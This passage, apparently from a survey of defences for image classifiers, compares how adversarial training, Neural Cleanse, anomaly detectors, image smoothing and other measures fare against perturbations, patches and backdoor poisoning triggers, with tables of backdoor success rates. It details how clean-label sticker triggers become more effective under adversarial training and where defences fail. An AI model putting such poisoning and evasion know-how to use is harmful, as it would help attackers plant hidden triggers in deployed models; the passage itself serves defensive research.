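Defences that alter the image fail against visible patterns such as a white square. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours or smooths the picture, then checks whether the model's confidence changes. These alterations remove many faint perturbations but leave the square visible. Taking a vote over noisy copies of the image fails for the same reason.

The experiment covered one perturbation attack and four triggers added by software, and Jin and colleagues chose the detectors' settings separately for each task. An adversarial patch would have been a useful third case, because it is as conspicuous as a backdoor trigger but works on an unmodified model. Model mutation is also too slow for live video on similar hardware. It took 230 to 437 milliseconds per image, compared with less than 8 for the classification itself.

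### Does adversarial training help the backdoor attacker?

Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training, which teaches a model to ignore small changes to its input, made models more likely to respond to a small backdoor trigger. They compared it with ordinary training after adding a sticker to 5% of the training images, all from the target class and all correctly labelled.

| Images | Backdoor success after ordinary training | After adversarial training |
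|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

A paper published at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 suggests that adversarial training discourages a model from relying on faint patterns, so it relies more on bold ones. A sticker that appears only on pictures of one class is a bold and dependable clue. The paper's reviewers thought this supported a narrower claim, that robust models pick up triggers more readily when the labels are correct.

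By contrast, *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that its backdoors succeeded every time after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. Error on clean test images was only 2% to 6%, so the task was probably easier than CIFAR-10.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the disagreement to the kind of change used in training. They trained CIFAR-10 models on poisoned data. Some of the attacks used in training changed pixel values, as in most work on perturbations, while others moved pixels slightly.

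| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3-pixel patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| 3-by-3-pixel patch | Pixel values changed by up to 12 out of 255 | About 80% | 100% |
| 3-by-3-pixel patch | Pixel values changed by up to 16 out of 255 | About 70% | Close to 0% |
| 3-by-3-pixel patch | Pixels moved | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole image | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
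| Faint cartoon over the whole image | Pixel values changed by up to 4 out of 255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Allowing larger changes to pixel values, up to a limit of about 12, made the patch trigger work better, which agrees with Weng and colleagues. Moving pixels distorts a small patch, and Gao, Wu and colleagues suspect that this is why the model doesn't learn to depend on it. Moving pixels at random was much less effective against the patch, which still worked 45% of the time at about the same clean accuracy.

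Since a developer doesn't know which trigger to expect, the two kinds of training can be combined. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average success of seven backdoors from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 56%, and one backdoor still worked 22.9% of the time. Another method, which repairs the model after training, lowered the CIFAR-10 average to 7.8% and left clean accuracy at 88.2%, but it requires a set of images known to be clean.

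Adversarial training also changes how well other backdoor defences work. Weng and colleagues tested two methods of finding poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set. The methods detected 82% and 100% of the poisoned images when these were mislabelled and the model was trained ordinarily, but about 50% and 48% when they were correctly labelled and the model was trained adversarially. The attacker had doctored half of the target class, so picking images from that class at random would have done as well.

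However, the adversarially trained model was easier to repair. The defender reconstructs the trigger, as in Neural Cleanse, and retrains the model on correctly labelled images that contain it. With a complicated watermark as the trigger on CIFAR-10, this reduced backdoor success from 99.7% to 39.3% in the ordinarily trained model and from 92.7% to 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. Both comparisons changed the labels as well as the training method, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

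These interactions make it risky to choose a defence for each attack separately. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead proposes a single defence and tests it against both backdoors and perturbations.

### Coverage by attack

Patches that take effect only when a trigger is present are hard to handle with defences designed for the older categories. Scanning the weights doesn't help, but a defender could run Neural Cleanse on pictures from the installed camera, which might reveal the trigger if all the pictures contain the attacker's patch. Yuan and colleagues' own tests are less encouraging, because detectors had trouble picking out single patched images.

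In the table, "shown" means an experiment supports the entry, "argued" means the entry follows from how the attack and the defence work, and "open" means the evidence above doesn't settle the question. Most "shown" entries describe attackers who hadn't prepared for the defence, and attackers who know which defence they face have often defeated it.

| Defence | Perturbation | Patch | Backdoor | Patch that waits for a trigger |
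|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of data, code and weights | No (shown) | No (shown) | Yes, if the control is complete (argued) | No (shown) |
| Adversarial training on small pixel changes | Partly (shown) | Little, unless the changes are large (shown) | Helps with some triggers, makes others work better (shown) | Open |
| Certificate for small pixel changes | Yes, within the limit (shown) | No (argued) | Only for triggers within the limit (argued) | Only for patterns within the limit (argued) |
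| Covering parts of the image | No (argued) | Designed for this | Yes, for a small trigger in one place (argued) | Yes, if the cover hides the patch or the trigger (argued) |
| Neural Cleanse | No (argued) | No (argued) | Yes for small fixed triggers, often not for worn objects (shown) | Perhaps, on pictures that include the patch (argued) |
| Detectors of unusual images | Yes (shown) | Open | Yes for simple triggers, less well for a watermark (shown) | Weakly, on single images (shown) |
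| Smoothing the image or reducing its colours | Often (shown) | Open | No (shown) | Open |
| Inspecting the scene | No, if the change is faint (argued) | Yes (argued) | Only if the trigger looks out of place (argued) | Yes, if the patch is visible (argued) |
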